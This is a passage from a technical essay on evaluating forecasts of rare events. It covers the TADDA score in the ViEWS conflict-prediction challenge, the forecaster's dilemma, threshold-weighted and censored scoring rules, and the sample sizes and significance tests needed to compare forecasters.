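The logarithm makes the target measure relative change, so a rise from 100 deaths to 270 counts about the same as a rise from 1,000 to 2,700. Adding 1 avoids taking the logarithm of zero and makes a rise from no deaths to one count as 0.693. Teams forecast two to seven months ahead for October 2020 to March 2021, which was then in the future, and for a test period from 2017 to 2019.

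The organisers announced squared error as the main measure, and many teams tuned their models to it. They also wanted to reward forecasts that got the direction of change right, so they devised the targeted absolute distance with direction augmentation, or TADDA. For a forecast $\hat y$ and an outcome $y$, the main version is

$$\text{TADDA} = |\hat y - y| + \begin{cases} |\hat y| - \epsilon & \text{if one is above } \epsilon \text{ and the other below } -\epsilon, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

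The tolerance $\epsilon$ was 0.048, or a change of about 5%. A forecast of 0.5 followed by an outcome of −0.5 has an absolute error of 1 and a penalty of 0.452 for the wrong direction, for a total of 1.452. A forecast of zero would have scored only its absolute error of 0.5, because zero has no direction and so never incurs the penalty.

None of the submitted models beat "no change" under TADDA on the country forecasts, though two teams beat it on the grid forecasts for the future months. The independent scoring committee decided to rely mainly on squared error, partly because TADDA would favour models that predicted hardly any change.

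#### The forecast that TADDA rewards

*Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (Bracher, Rüter and colleagues, 2023) explains this result by deriving the optimal point forecast, the single number with the best expected score given a forecaster's beliefs. Let $\pi_+$ be her probability of a rise larger than the tolerance and $\pi_-$ her probability of a fall larger than the tolerance.

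- If neither probability is above 50%, she should report her median, which lies within the tolerance.
- If $\pi_+$ is above 50% but no higher than $\tfrac12(1+\pi_-)$, she should report exactly $\epsilon$, a 5% rise.
- If $\pi_+$ is higher still, she should report the value that the outcome has a probability of $\tfrac12(1-\pi_-)$ of staying below. This is lower than her median whenever she sees any chance of a fall.

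The rules for a likely fall mirror these. The last rule follows from the same argument as the median. Raising a report above $\epsilon$ helps if the outcome is higher and hurts if it is lower. If deaths fall, it hurts twice, because it also increases the penalty. A forecaster who sees a 55% chance of a rise and a 30% chance of a fall should therefore report a rise of only 5%, even if she expects any rise to be tenfold.

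In one simulated example, a forecaster knows the true distribution, which has a mean of 0.167 and a median of 0.120. The best forecast under TADDA is 0.060. Forecasting the mean has an expected score of 0.219, which is worse than the 0.216 for forecasting zero. Under plain absolute error, the mean would score 0.195 and zero would still score 0.216, so in this example the direction penalty alone puts "no change" ahead. A team that forecast the mean perfectly, which is the best forecast under squared error, could still have lost to "no change" under TADDA.

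Bracher and colleagues then tested the explanation on real data. For each African country, they took the death counts from the last nine available months and treated each as equally likely to recur. From this distribution they calculated two forecasts, the mean and the optimal point forecast for TADDA. They compared both with "no change" and with the ViEWS ensemble, a weighted combination of the competition's models. The scores are averages over 2017 to 2019 and all six lead times.

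| Forecast | Squared error | TADDA |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.800 | 0.374 |
| ViEWS ensemble | 0.559 | 0.385 |
| Nine-month distribution, mean | 0.575 | 0.382 |
| Nine-month distribution, tailored to TADDA | 0.662 | 0.363 |

"No change" is clearly the worst of the four under squared error and second best under TADDA. The two nine-month forecasts come from the same distribution, and each does better under the measure it was designed for. These results support the explanation well, although the ensemble scores only 0.011 worse than "no change" under TADDA. The committee overstated its case in saying that no model could beat "no change", because even the mean forecast did slightly better under TADDA with three to seven months of history instead of nine.

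The tailored forecast beat "no change" partly by predicting change less often than change occurred. It predicted exactly zero change in 78.8% of cases, while deaths were unchanged in 72.0%, so it isn't a better warning system. I think this underprediction is a stronger objection to TADDA than the ranking itself, because teams would have learned to do the same if TADDA had been the main measure.

#### When almost every observation is zero

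Conflict data are *zero-inflated*, meaning that they contain far more zeros than standard count distributions would produce. The problem is most severe on the grid, where *Predicting (de-)escalation of sub-national violence using gradient boosting*, published by one of the competing teams in 2022, puts the share of zero changes at 99.56%. The team found that the direction penalty altered TADDA scores only in the third or fourth decimal place, so on the grid TADDA was practically the same as absolute error.

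"No change" also beat the organisers' benchmark model on the grid under squared error, by 0.032 to 0.047. Forecasting the mean minimises expected squared error, so this score doesn't automatically favour zero. The benchmark must have predicted changes that were too large or in the wrong places. This may be because the organisers had removed 99% of the cases without change from its training data to save computing time.

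The team knew that its model had a larger squared error than the alternative, but submitted it because it was better at predicting when violence would change. The team proposed judging models by the concordance correlation coefficient, which measures how closely forecasts match outcomes, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. A constant forecast scores zero on this measure, which removes the advantage of "no change", but the measure rewards exaggeration. A forecaster whose best estimates have a correlation of 0.4 with the outcomes scores 0.28 by reporting them and 0.40 by multiplying each estimate's distance from the average by 2.5.

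Timing made the grid forecasts harder still. In 43% of the cell-months with deaths, the same cell had no deaths in the month before or the month after. A target based on change turns each of these isolated months into a rise followed by a fall. A model with up-to-date data can easily predict the fall because violence has just occurred, but this shows little ability to forecast peace. The team's own model scored poorly on individual cells and months but well on the pseudo-Earth Mover Divergence, which suggests that it could identify dangerous areas but not predict when violence would occur there.

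### The later challenge and its full distributions

For its next challenge, in 2023 and 2024, ViEWS asked for a probability distribution of the number of deaths instead of a single number for the change in deaths. Hegre and colleagues argue that single-number forecasts cluster around zero in places where a war may be about to start, which is where a warning would be most useful. Thirteen teams submitted forecasts for 2018 to 2023 and for July 2024 to June 2025, a period that was still in the future when they submitted.

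The main score was the CRPS, applied to the number of deaths and not its logarithm. One secondary score assessed 90% prediction intervals, and another was a logarithmic score for ranges of deaths, such as 0, 1–2 and 3–5. To avoid infinite penalties, the organisers added one imaginary draw to each of 11 ranges, on top of the 1,000 draws that represented each team's distribution. This makes the score slightly improper, as a floor under the logarithmic score does, because a forecaster does best to report zero for any range that she thinks has less than about a 0.1% chance.

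The benchmark forecasts show how much a distribution can help. Always forecasting zero deaths had an average CRPS of 56.8 across countries and months from 2018 to 2023. The Conflictology benchmark, which treats a country's last 12 monthly death counts as equally likely to recur, averaged 49.4 and beat the zero forecast in every year except 2022. Repeating the last known count, with a little randomness added, averaged 158.2.

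Most of that last figure comes from 2023, when repeating the last count scored 679 and forecasting zero scored 54. The benchmark must have kept predicting very high numbers of deaths after a spike in fighting had subsided. Hegre and colleagues say that it failed to predict new wars, but that can't explain its score in 2023, because a forecast that is too low does no worse than a forecast of zero.

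On the grid, where 99% of the counts are zero, distributions helped much less. The best benchmark, which used the recent history of each cell and its neighbours, had the same CRPS as "always zero" to two decimal places (0.45) and a slightly better logarithmic score (0.09 against 0.11).

The organisers planned to publish their full evaluation in autumn 2025. In February 2025, interim standings from PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute that launched the challenge, ranked Conflictology first for both countries and grid cells, ahead of every team. Those standings covered only the first months of the forecast year, and a few large wars can decide a ranking over such a short period.

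In *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results for their own entry. Their grid models beat the benchmarks on all three scores with very few exceptions, though by small margins. In simulations, they found that small margins can reflect large differences in quality when nearly every observation is zero. Their models also won clearly on countries and years with violence alone, but choosing cases by their outcome favours any model that predicts violence more readily. The simulations are better evidence that distributions improved the forecasts, but they don't show whether the models could predict when a new conflict was about to begin.

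## Can a score emphasise rare outcomes and stay proper?

A scorer can emphasise extremes without rewarding forecasters who always predict them, provided the emphasis doesn't depend on what happened. If a health agency scored only the weeks with a surge in admissions, to stop ordinary weeks from dominating the average, someone who predicted a surge every week would do very well.

### The forecaster's dilemma

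The public often judges forecasters only after a disaster, and Lerch and colleagues give several examples. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it. After a 2009 earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter in a case about the failure to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. If people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, forecasters do best by always predicting one. Lerch and colleagues call this problem the *forecaster's dilemma*.

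They demonstrate it with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part $\mu$, which has a variance of 1/3, and noise with a variance of 2/3. Both are normally distributed around zero, so the outcomes follow a standard normal distribution. Three forecasters compete:

- The perfect forecaster knows $\mu$ and reports the true distribution, which is centred on $\mu$.
- The unconditional forecaster doesn't know $\mu$ and reports a standard normal distribution every time.
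- The extremist knows $\mu$ but adds 2.5 to every forecast.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, top 5% | Logarithmic score, all outcomes | Logarithmic score, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

Over all outcomes, the extremist is far behind. Among the top 5%, which are those above 1.64, she comes first under both scores.

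The extremist wins on the extreme cases because extreme outcomes are usually due more to noise than to anything predictable. The top 5% of outcomes average about 2.06, but on average only a third of that, 0.69, comes from $\mu$. The perfect forecasts for these cases are therefore centred about 1.37 too low, while the extremist's are centred about 1.13 too high. The dilemma is worst for events that are hard to predict, since the perfect forecaster wins even on the extreme cases when $\mu$ explains most of the variation. If we score the centres of the forecasts by squared error, the extremist wins on the top 5% only if noise makes up more than about 61% of the variance.

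### Why weighting the outcomes makes a score improper

Scoring only extreme outcomes is a special case of multiplying each score by a weight $w(y)$ that depends on the outcome $y$. The weight is 1 for extreme outcomes and 0 for the others. Counting a surge week ten times and an ordinary week once is less drastic but has the same flaw.

Suppose a forecaster's beliefs have density $g$, she reports density $f$, and $S$ is a proper score. Her expected weighted score is

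$$\int w(y)\,S(f,y)\,g(y)\,dy = C\int S(f,y)\,\frac{w(y)g(y)}{C}\,dy, \qquad C = \int w(y)g(y)\,dy.$$

Dividing by $C$ turns $w(y)g(y)$ into a density. The right-hand side is therefore $C$ times the score she would expect if she believed $w(y)g(y)/C$ instead of $g(y)$. Since $S$ is proper, her best report is

$$f(y) = \frac{w(y)g(y)}{C},$$

the density she believes in, multiplied by the weight and rescaled. The same argument works for yes/no events. If a scorer counts each occurrence of a 2% event 49 times, the two weighted possibilities are $0.02 \times 49 = 0.98$ and $0.98 \times 1 = 0.98$, so the forecaster's best report is 50%. If the scorer ignores every case in which the event doesn't happen, her best report is 100%.

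#### Selecting cases by the forecast

Lerch and colleagues point out that it is legitimate to select cases by what the forecaster said. Her high-risk forecasts should be calibrated on their own, so evaluators can check them separately. Selecting cases by outcome doesn't allow a similar check, because no one knows what average probability a good forecaster should have given on days when a tornado struck. That depends on how predictable tornadoes are.

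Selecting cases by forecast can still encourage dishonest forecasts in a contest if the forecasters know the rule. Taggart imagines a weather agency using squared error to compare systems A and B on heavy rain, where B's operators see A's forecast first. Suppose the agency scores only hours when at least one system forecasts 20 mm or more. If A forecasts 5 mm and B's operators expect 15 mm, an honest forecast from B leaves the hour unscored. If B's operators forecast 20 mm instead, the hour is scored and they expect to beat A, because 20 is closer to 15 than 5 is. If the agency selects hours by A's forecast alone, B's operators have no reason to exaggerate, but A's developers can avoid the comparison by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm.

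### Weighting the thresholds instead

The threshold-weighted CRPS gives some of the Brier scores that make up the CRPS more weight than others:

$$\text{twCRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w(x)\,\big(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}\big)^2\,dx.$$

The weight now depends on the threshold $x$ and not on the outcome $y$. Each Brier score is proper, and a sum of proper scores with fixed, non-negative weights is also proper. If the weight is 1 above a threshold $t$ and 0 below it, the scorer still counts every week, and any probability a forecaster gave to a surge worsens her score in an ordinary week.

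Allen (2023), in *Weighted scoringRules*, describes an equivalent calculation that is easy to do by hand. Replace every value below $t$ with $t$, in both the forecast and the outcome, and calculate the ordinary CRPS. (Scoring the logarithms of case counts is also a form of threshold weighting, but it gives low thresholds more weight than high ones.)

Suppose a hospital has 60 admissions in an ordinary week and 200 in a surge, and each week has a 10% chance of a surge. The scorer counts only thresholds above 100. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance of 60 and a 10% chance of 200 has $F(x) = 0.9$ between 100 and 200. In a surge week her score is $0.9^2 \times 100 = 81$, and in an ordinary week it is $0.1^2 \times 100 = 1$. The table compares her with three other forecasters.

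| Forecast | twCRPS, surge week | twCRPS, ordinary week | Expected twCRPS | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 for certain | 100 | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| 60 (90%) or 200 (10%) | 81 | 1 | 9 | 12.6 |
| 50 (90%) or 200 (10%) | 81 | 1 | 9 | 20.7 |
| 200 for certain | 0 | 100 | 90 | 126 |

If the agency scored only surge weeks, "200 for certain" would win with a perfect score, but under the twCRPS it comes last by a wide margin. The third forecaster is right about the risk of a surge but expects too few admissions in ordinary weeks. She loses to "60 for certain" under the CRPS and beats it under the twCRPS, so the weighting favours a forecaster who is good at judging the risk of a surge, which is what the hospital cares about.

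The weighting helps the second forecaster much less, although she was right about everything. Her expected score is 10% better than that of "60 for certain" with or without the weights, and "60 for certain" still beats her in nine weeks out of ten, scoring 0 to her 1. Threshold weighting therefore doesn't stop a status-quo forecast from winning most comparisons.

In the simulation, threshold weighting restores the correct ranking of the forecasters. With a weight of 1 above 1.64, the perfect forecaster has a twCRPS of 0.018, the unconditional forecaster 0.019 and the extremist 0.575. The first two scores are close because even the perfect forecaster can predict little about when an extreme outcome will occur.

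### Conditional and censored likelihood

The logarithmic score has weighted versions too, which Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk proposed in 2011. Let $P_w = \int w(x)f(x)\,dx$. If the weight is 1 in a region of interest and 0 elsewhere, $P_w$ is the probability that the forecaster gives to that region. The conditional likelihood score is

$$\text{CL}(f,y) = -w(y)\ln\frac{f(y)}{P_w},$$

and the censored likelihood score is

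$$\text{CSL}(f,y) = -w(y)\ln f(y) - \big(1-w(y)\big)\ln(1-P_w).$$

The conditional and censored scores both weight the outcome, yet both are proper. The conditional score divides by $P_w$, so only the forecaster's relative probabilities within the region affect it, and she gains nothing by moving probability into the region. The censored score doesn't divide by $P_w$, but when the outcome falls outside the region, it penalises her for the probability she gave to the region.

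The conditional score is a poor test of warnings, because it ignores how likely the forecaster thought the event was. Suppose a surge can bring either 200 or 400 admissions, and two forecasters consider these sizes equally likely. One gives a surge a 10% chance, the other 0.1%. If 200 people are admitted, both forecasters have a conditional score of $-\ln 0.5 = 0.69$, but their censored scores are $-\ln 0.05 = 3.00$ and $-\ln 0.0005 = 7.60$. In a week without a surge, their censored scores are 0.105 and 0.001.

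Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, show that in cases like this the censored score is the conditional score plus the logarithmic score for the yes/no question of whether the outcome will fall in the region. They extend this to other proper scores by scoring the forecast's shape within the region and adding a proper score for the probability that the outcome falls there.

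In the simulation, both scores put the perfect forecaster first and the extremist last. The censored scores are 0.164 for the perfect forecaster, 0.204 for the unconditional forecaster and 2.205 for the extremist. If a status-quo forecast gives a surge no chance, the conditional score involves dividing by zero. Allen recommends conditional scores only if the weight is positive everywhere or the events aren't rare. The censored score, like the ordinary logarithmic score, is infinite if the status-quo forecast is wrong. The twCRPS stays finite, so it is more practical when some competitors forecast "no change".

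### Scores as averages over decisions

A yes/no event has only one threshold to predict, so the scorer can't weight some thresholds more than others. The scorer can instead weight the decisions that people make with the forecast.

Suppose protection against an event costs $c$, and someone without it will lose 1 unit if the event happens. She should protect herself when the event's probability is at least $c$. If she does and the event doesn't happen, she loses $c$ more than someone who knew the outcome in advance. If she doesn't and the event happens, she loses 1, while that person would have paid $c$, so her extra loss is $1-c$.

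Now imagine many people with different values of $c$, all relying on the same forecast $p$. Those with $c$ at or below $p$ act, and the rest don't. If $w(c)$ is the weight the scorer gives to people with cost $c$, their total extra loss is

$$S(p,1) = \int_p^1 (1-c)\,w(c)\,dc, \qquad S(p,0) = \int_0^p c\,w(c)\,dc.$$

This score is proper for any non-negative weight, as long as the integrals are finite. Apart from technicalities, every proper score for yes/no events has this form. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the idea to a 1966 paper by Shuford and colleagues.

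With a constant weight of 2, the integrals are $(1-p)^2$ and $p^2$, which is the Brier score. The Brier score therefore treats decision-makers as spread evenly over all costs from 0 to 1. With a weight of $1/(c(1-c))$, the integrals are $-\ln p$ and $-\ln(1-p)$, which is the logarithmic score. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) describes this weighting as spreading people evenly over the log-odds of their costs. The logarithmic score gives people who act at risks between 1% and 2% about 18 times as much weight as those who act between 50% and 51%, while the Brier score weights the two groups equally.

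These integrals also show why a report of 0.1% had less regret than a report of 10% when the true risk was 2%. A wrong forecast only misleads people whose $c$ lies between the forecast and the truth. A report of 10% leads everyone whose $c$ is between 2% and 10% to take needless precautions. The people left unprotected by a report of 0.1% are those whose $c$ is between 0.1% and 2%, a range less than a quarter as wide. The Brier score gives equal weight to every value of $c$, so the lower report has the better expected score.

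#### A score for people who act at a 1% risk

If the users of a forecast act when the risk reaches 1%, a scorer can put all the weight at $c = 1\%$. The penalty is then 0.01 for a forecast of 1% or more when nothing happens, and 0.99 for a lower forecast when the event happens. Like percentage correct, which puts all the weight at $c = 50\%$, this score is proper but not strictly proper.

This change of threshold reverses the old verdict on Finley's tornado forecasts. For people who should act at a 1% risk, his 72 false alarms carry a penalty of 0.01 each and his 23 missed tornadoes 0.99 each, for a total of 23.5. The total is 50.5 for always forecasting "no tornado" and 27.5 for taking precautions every time. These people were better off with Finley's warnings than with either fixed policy, even though always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct more often.

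To make the score strictly proper, one has to give some weight to every range of thresholds, however narrow, as *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) explains. A convenient choice is the Beta family, where $w(c)$ is proportional to $c^{\alpha-1}(1-c)^{\beta-1}$. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that this family includes both the Brier and the logarithmic score. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 99$, the average threshold is 1% and fewer than one person in a hundred has a threshold above 5%. These are the regrets under the two 1% scores when the true risk is 2%:

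| Reported probability | All weight at 1% | Beta weight averaging 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0113 |
| 0.1% | 0.0100 | 0.0095 |
| 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.0013 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.0013 |

Now 10% has much less regret than 0.1%, which matches Jewson's intuition. But these scores hardly distinguish 10% from 100%, because almost everyone they represent would already have acted at 10%. They don't reward exaggerated warnings in general. If the true risk is 0.1%, always forecasting 100% has a regret of 0.0090 under the Beta weight, while always forecasting 0% has a regret of only 0.00005.

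*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* finds no obvious reason to prefer one strictly proper score over another. Knowing who will use the forecast provides a reason. The weight is much harder to choose for a public platform whose readers face many different decisions.

A score for numerical forecasts can weight levels of the outcome and values of $c$ separately. The twCRPS weights only the levels, and at each one it still treats people as evenly spread over $c$. A hospital that prepares for any number of admissions with at least a 1% chance of being exceeded should ask for the 99% quantile. The 99% quantile score puts all the weight at $c = 1\%$ for every number of admissions. Some researchers similarly weight the quantile levels inside the CRPS. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) considers this generally less useful than weighting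 thresholds, because it emphasises parts of the forecast distribution instead of particular outcomes. That objection is good if the scorer cares about a fixed danger level, but not if the user plans around a fixed level of risk.

### Taggart's method for single-number forecasts

Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to emphasise extremes when forecasters report a single number. Taggart found one by splitting the squared error at a threshold $t$ into two parts, one for low values and one for high values. For a forecast $m$ and an outcome $y$, the high part is

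$$S_t(m,y) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if both are below } t,\\ (m-y)^2 & \text{if neither is below } t,\\ (y-t)^2 & \text{if } m < t \le y,\\ (m-t)^2 + 2(m-t)(t-y) & \text{if } y < t \le m. \end{cases}$$

The low part is whatever remains of the squared error. Like the squared error itself, both parts are consistent for the mean.

With a threshold of 20 mm of rain, a forecast of 10 mm gets a high-part penalty of 100 if 30 mm falls. A forecast of 30 mm gets a penalty of 300 if 10 mm falls. The total squared error is 400 in both cases.

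The difference arises because the score adds up the results of many investment decisions. Each investor can pay a fixed cost $\theta$, which varies between investors, for a project that will return $y$, and invests only if the forecast return exceeds $\theta$. The squared error is twice the total losses and missed profits of all investors misled by the forecast, and the high part counts only those with $\theta$ above $t$. Investors with costs between 20 and 30 each miss a profit of at most 10 when 30 follows a forecast of 10, but lose between 10 and 20 when 10 follows a forecast of 30.

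Taggart tested the method on 10,000 simulated cases in which system A was more accurate for outcomes below 10 and system B for outcomes above 10. Their mean squared errors were 4.14 and 4.02, a difference that could be due to chance. Splitting the error at 10 gave 0.61 for A and 2.65 for B on the low part, and 3.53 for A and 1.36 for B on the high part. An agency could therefore use A for ordinary conditions and B for extremes. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) reports that, for real forecasts, a threshold-weighted squared error showed that meteorologists were better than automated guidance at predicting temperature extremes.

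But the method can't recover a warning that a single-number forecast leaves out. The earlier forecaster saw a 70% chance that a count would stay at 100 and a 30% chance that it would jump to 1,000, so her mean is 370. If the scorer emphasises values above 500, every forecast up to 500 has the same expected score, and "no change" ties with her best report. A single-number forecast can beat "no change" on this score only if the expected value is above the threshold.

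#### Which weather model is better at extremes?

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice between these methods can change a practical conclusion. Earlier studies had reached different conclusions about whether AI weather models predict extremes as well as physics-based models do. Biegert and colleagues compared three AI models with the physics-based model of the European weather centre ECMWF on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. All four models forecast the same places and times, one to ten days ahead.

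When Biegert and colleagues scored only the cases in which a record was broken, the physics-based model tended to come first. When they used weighted scores on all cases, the AI models generally did better. The AI models predicted extremes too rarely, so most of their penalties came from misses. The physics-based model predicted extremes more often, and most of its penalties came from false alarms, which aren't counted when only record-breaking cases are scored.

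The first ranking is unreliable because of the forecaster's dilemma. The second isn't neutral either, because the threshold-weighted squared error penalises a false alarm three times as much as a miss of the same size, as in the rain example. It is also consistent for the mean, which models trained on squared error already aim to predict. Biegert and colleagues therefore also recalibrated each model's forecasts into distributions before scoring them with a threshold-weighted CRPS. They attribute the differences in scores mainly to miscalibration rather than to how well the models could tell extreme cases from ordinary ones. A user who can correct a model's biases may therefore have less reason to care which model ranks first.

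### What weighting costs

A score with zero weight below a threshold can't distinguish between forecasts that differ only below it. In the hospital example, the forecasters who expected 50 and 60 admissions in an ordinary week got identical twCRPS scores, although one was right and the other wrong. Weighting also discards information, so it doesn't necessarily make it easier to identify the better forecaster from a given number of events.

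A smoother weight reduces this insensitivity. Lerch and colleagues also tried one that rises gradually from just above 0 to 1 around the threshold. With that weight, the perfect forecaster scored 0.053, the unconditional forecaster 0.062 and the extremist 0.673. Another option is to add an unweighted score to the weighted one, as *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) does when training models. For comparing forecasters, publishing both scores separately would be more informative than either adjustment.

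The scorer must also choose the weight before the outcome is known and tell the forecasters what it is. Otherwise the emphasis can depend on the outcome, which brings back the original problem. Suppose the hospital's scorer looks at thresholds above 100 after a surge and at thresholds below 100 after an ordinary week, because those seem most relevant. A forecaster who reports a probability $p$ of a surge, and otherwise expects 60 admissions, now receives a penalty of $100(1-p)^2$ in a surge week and $40p^2$ in an ordinary one. If the true risk is 10%, her best report is 22%. Even a scorer who uses the same weight every week can choose the winner by picking that weight afterwards. In the hospital table, "60 for certain" beats "50 or 200" under the CRPS and loses to it under the twCRPS.

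No choice of weight can make a proper score fully reliable about the far tail. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a result by Brehmer and Strokorb that, under weak conditions, for any true distribution there is another with a very different tail whose expected score is as close to the best possible as one likes. For example, a forecaster could mix a one-in-a-million chance of far more extreme values into the true distribution. This would worsen her expected logarithmic score by at most about one millionth, but she might greatly overstate the risk of the largest disasters.

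## How many events does it take to judge a forecaster?

Judging a forecaster of rare events usually takes a few dozen events, and collecting that many takes more questions when the events are rarer. The earlier set of fifty questions, each with a 2% risk, contained only one event on average.

### A sample-size calculation

Suppose the true risk is 2% on every question and the questions are independent. A forecaster who always says 2% then has an expected Brier score 0.0004 better on each question than one who always says 0%. She gains 0.0396 when an event happens and loses 0.0004 when it doesn't, so the standard deviation of her gain is $0.04 \times \sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98} = 0.0056$, or 14 times the mean. Over $n$ questions, the standard error of her average gain is $0.0056/\sqrt{n}$.

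A one-sided test at the 5% level requires a lead of 1.645 standard errors. Her expected lead reaches that size after $(1.645 \times 14)^2$, or about 530 questions. But her actual lead will fall short of its expected value about half the time, so 530 questions give her only an even chance of passing the test. For an 80% chance (80% *power*), her expected lead must be $1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487$ standard errors, which takes about 1,200 questions.

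These figures treat the average gain as normally distributed. One can check them by counting events, because the 2% forecaster is ahead whenever more than 1% of the questions end in an event. With 530 questions, she needs at least six events to be ahead, and the binomial distribution gives a 95.4% chance of that. However, she has only an even chance of a statistically convincing lead.

By the twofold rule, the two forecasters would have equal expected scores if the true risk were 1%, so an exact test checks whether more events occurred than would be likely at that risk. With 1,200 questions, the chance of 19 or more events is only 3.7% at a 1% risk, but 87% at a 2% risk. The normal approximation slightly overestimated the number of questions needed, since an exact test reaches 80% power with only about 900.

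For any true risk $q$, the approximate formula for comparing $q$ with "never" is

$$n = \frac{4z^2(1-q)}{q},$$

where $z$ is 2.487 for 80% power. The expected number of events, $nq$, is about 24 for any small risk. With a risk of 0.1%, it takes nearly 25,000 questions to collect them. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) proves a similar result for prediction intervals. For some pairs of forecasters, every possible test needs a number of misses that doesn't shrink as the intervals become more cautious. The number of forecasts therefore grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the intended chance of a miss.

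The logarithmic score rules out an exact zero much sooner, because one event is enough and 149 questions have a 95% chance of containing at least one. Comparing 2% with 0.1% takes about 650 questions for 80% power under the logarithmic score and 1,340 under the Brier score. The logarithmic score needs fewer questions because it gives 2% a better expected score than 0.1% whenever the true risk is above 0.64%, while the Brier score does so only above 1.05%. The logarithmic score doesn't extract more information from the same events.

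#### When questions are not independent

Related questions contain less information than the same number of independent ones. If questions come in groups of $m$, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of questions is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

If 1,200 questions come in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.2 between questions in the same group, the effective number of questions is $1{,}200/2.8$, or about 430. That is too few to give even a 50% chance of passing the test. With this correlation, when one event happens, each other question in its group has about a 22% chance of an event instead of 2%. If all ten questions in each group always resolve the same way, as some sets of questions about AI progress nearly do, the effective number is 120.

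### The Diebold–Mariano test

The usual way to test whether one forecaster is better than another is a method that the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. It takes the difference between the two forecasters' scores on each occasion and divides the average difference by its estimated standard error:

$$t = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{\bar S_F - \bar S_G}{\hat\sigma}.$$

Here $\bar S_F$ and $\bar S_G$ are the average scores. If the forecasters are equally good and the sample is large, $t$ is approximately standard normal, so a value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level.

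The estimate $\hat\sigma$ should allow for dependence between score differences. For example, neighbouring forecasts made four quarters ahead can be affected by the same surprises in up to three of those quarters. For forecasts $k$ steps ahead, Lerch and colleagues describe an estimate that takes the variance of the score differences and adds twice the covariances between those up to $k-1$ steps apart.

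With rare events, the test can fail badly. If the true risk is 1%, forecasts of 0% and 2% have the same expected Brier score, but 50 questions have a 60.5% chance of containing no event. When that happens, the score difference is the same on every question, so its estimated standard error is zero and $t$ is infinite in favour of the 0% forecast. The test therefore wrongly finds a difference more than half the time, instead of the intended 5%.

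In simulations, *Comparing tail forecasts* finds that the Diebold–Mariano test and its usual small-sample corrections don't hold their error rates at the intended level far into the tail. A bootstrap version, which estimates how $t$ varies by resampling the data, largely holds its error rate at that level.

### Do weighted scores need fewer events?

Weighted scores such as the threshold-weighted CRPS concentrate on extreme outcomes. When Lerch and colleagues tested whether this helps identify the better forecaster of extremes more quickly, they found little advantage over the plain logarithmic score.

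In one simulation, the outcomes followed a standard normal distribution. One forecaster reported that distribution, and the other reported a Student *t* distribution with the same variance and heavier tails. Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk had earlier suggested that weighted scores gained power as the threshold moved further into the tail. But their design also increased the sample size, to keep five expected outcomes beyond the threshold. It used about 220 outcomes for a threshold of −2 and about 3,700 for −3. When Lerch and colleagues gave the plain logarithmic score the same large samples, it performed at least as well as the weighted scores.

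The reason is a theorem of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. If one of two fully specified distributions is true, the most powerful test at a given error rate compares the probability densities they gave to the whole sample. With independent outcomes, this is the same as comparing total logarithmic scores:

$$\sum_i \ln f_1(y_i) - \sum_i \ln f_0(y_i) > \text{a constant}.$$

A weighted score leaves out some of the evidence in this sum. The Diebold–Mariano test has to estimate the constant, so its power can be below the theoretical limit.

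The theorem doesn't apply when both forecasts are wrong, so Lerch and colleagues also tested that case, using 100 outcomes and forecasts that differed only for positive values. When the true distribution had a light tail, the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored likelihood score identified the better forecast more often as the threshold rose. When the true tail was heavy, their chance of identifying it fell to zero, and they increasingly favoured the forecast whose tail was too light. If no outcome passes the threshold, both scores favour the forecast that gave less probability to the tail. For the same reason, a forecaster who always says "never" gets the best score on a short run of questions in which no event occurs. The same effect may also explain some of the scores' apparent advantage when the true tail was light.

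Lerch and colleagues also compared four models of US economic growth and inflation over 106 quarters. The threshold-weighted CRPS mostly agreed with the ordinary CRPS about which model was best, but the differences were generally less significant.

#### When only one region matters

Holzmann and Klar reply that these simulations did not test the main purpose of weighting. A forecaster may predict large losses well and gains poorly. An unweighted score penalizes her errors on gains, which are irrelevant to someone who cares only about losses. In the simulations where the two forecasts differed only for positive values, both were correct for negative values, so there were no irrelevant errors to ignore.

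In a simulation of their own, the true distribution was again standard normal. One forecast had too heavy a left tail and the other too heavy a right tail. The two were equally wrong by the unweighted scores, and the Diebold–Mariano test favoured the first only about 2.5% of the time, the rate expected by chance. With scores weighted towards positive outcomes, the test favoured the first more often, because that forecast exactly matched the true distribution for those outcomes.

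Holzmann and Klar also prove that the censored likelihood score gives the most powerful one-sided test among weighted scores that ignore a forecast's shape outside the region of interest. The test's hypotheses specify only the forecast's shape inside the region and the region's total probability, whereas the Neyman–Pearson argument for the plain score requires two complete distributions.

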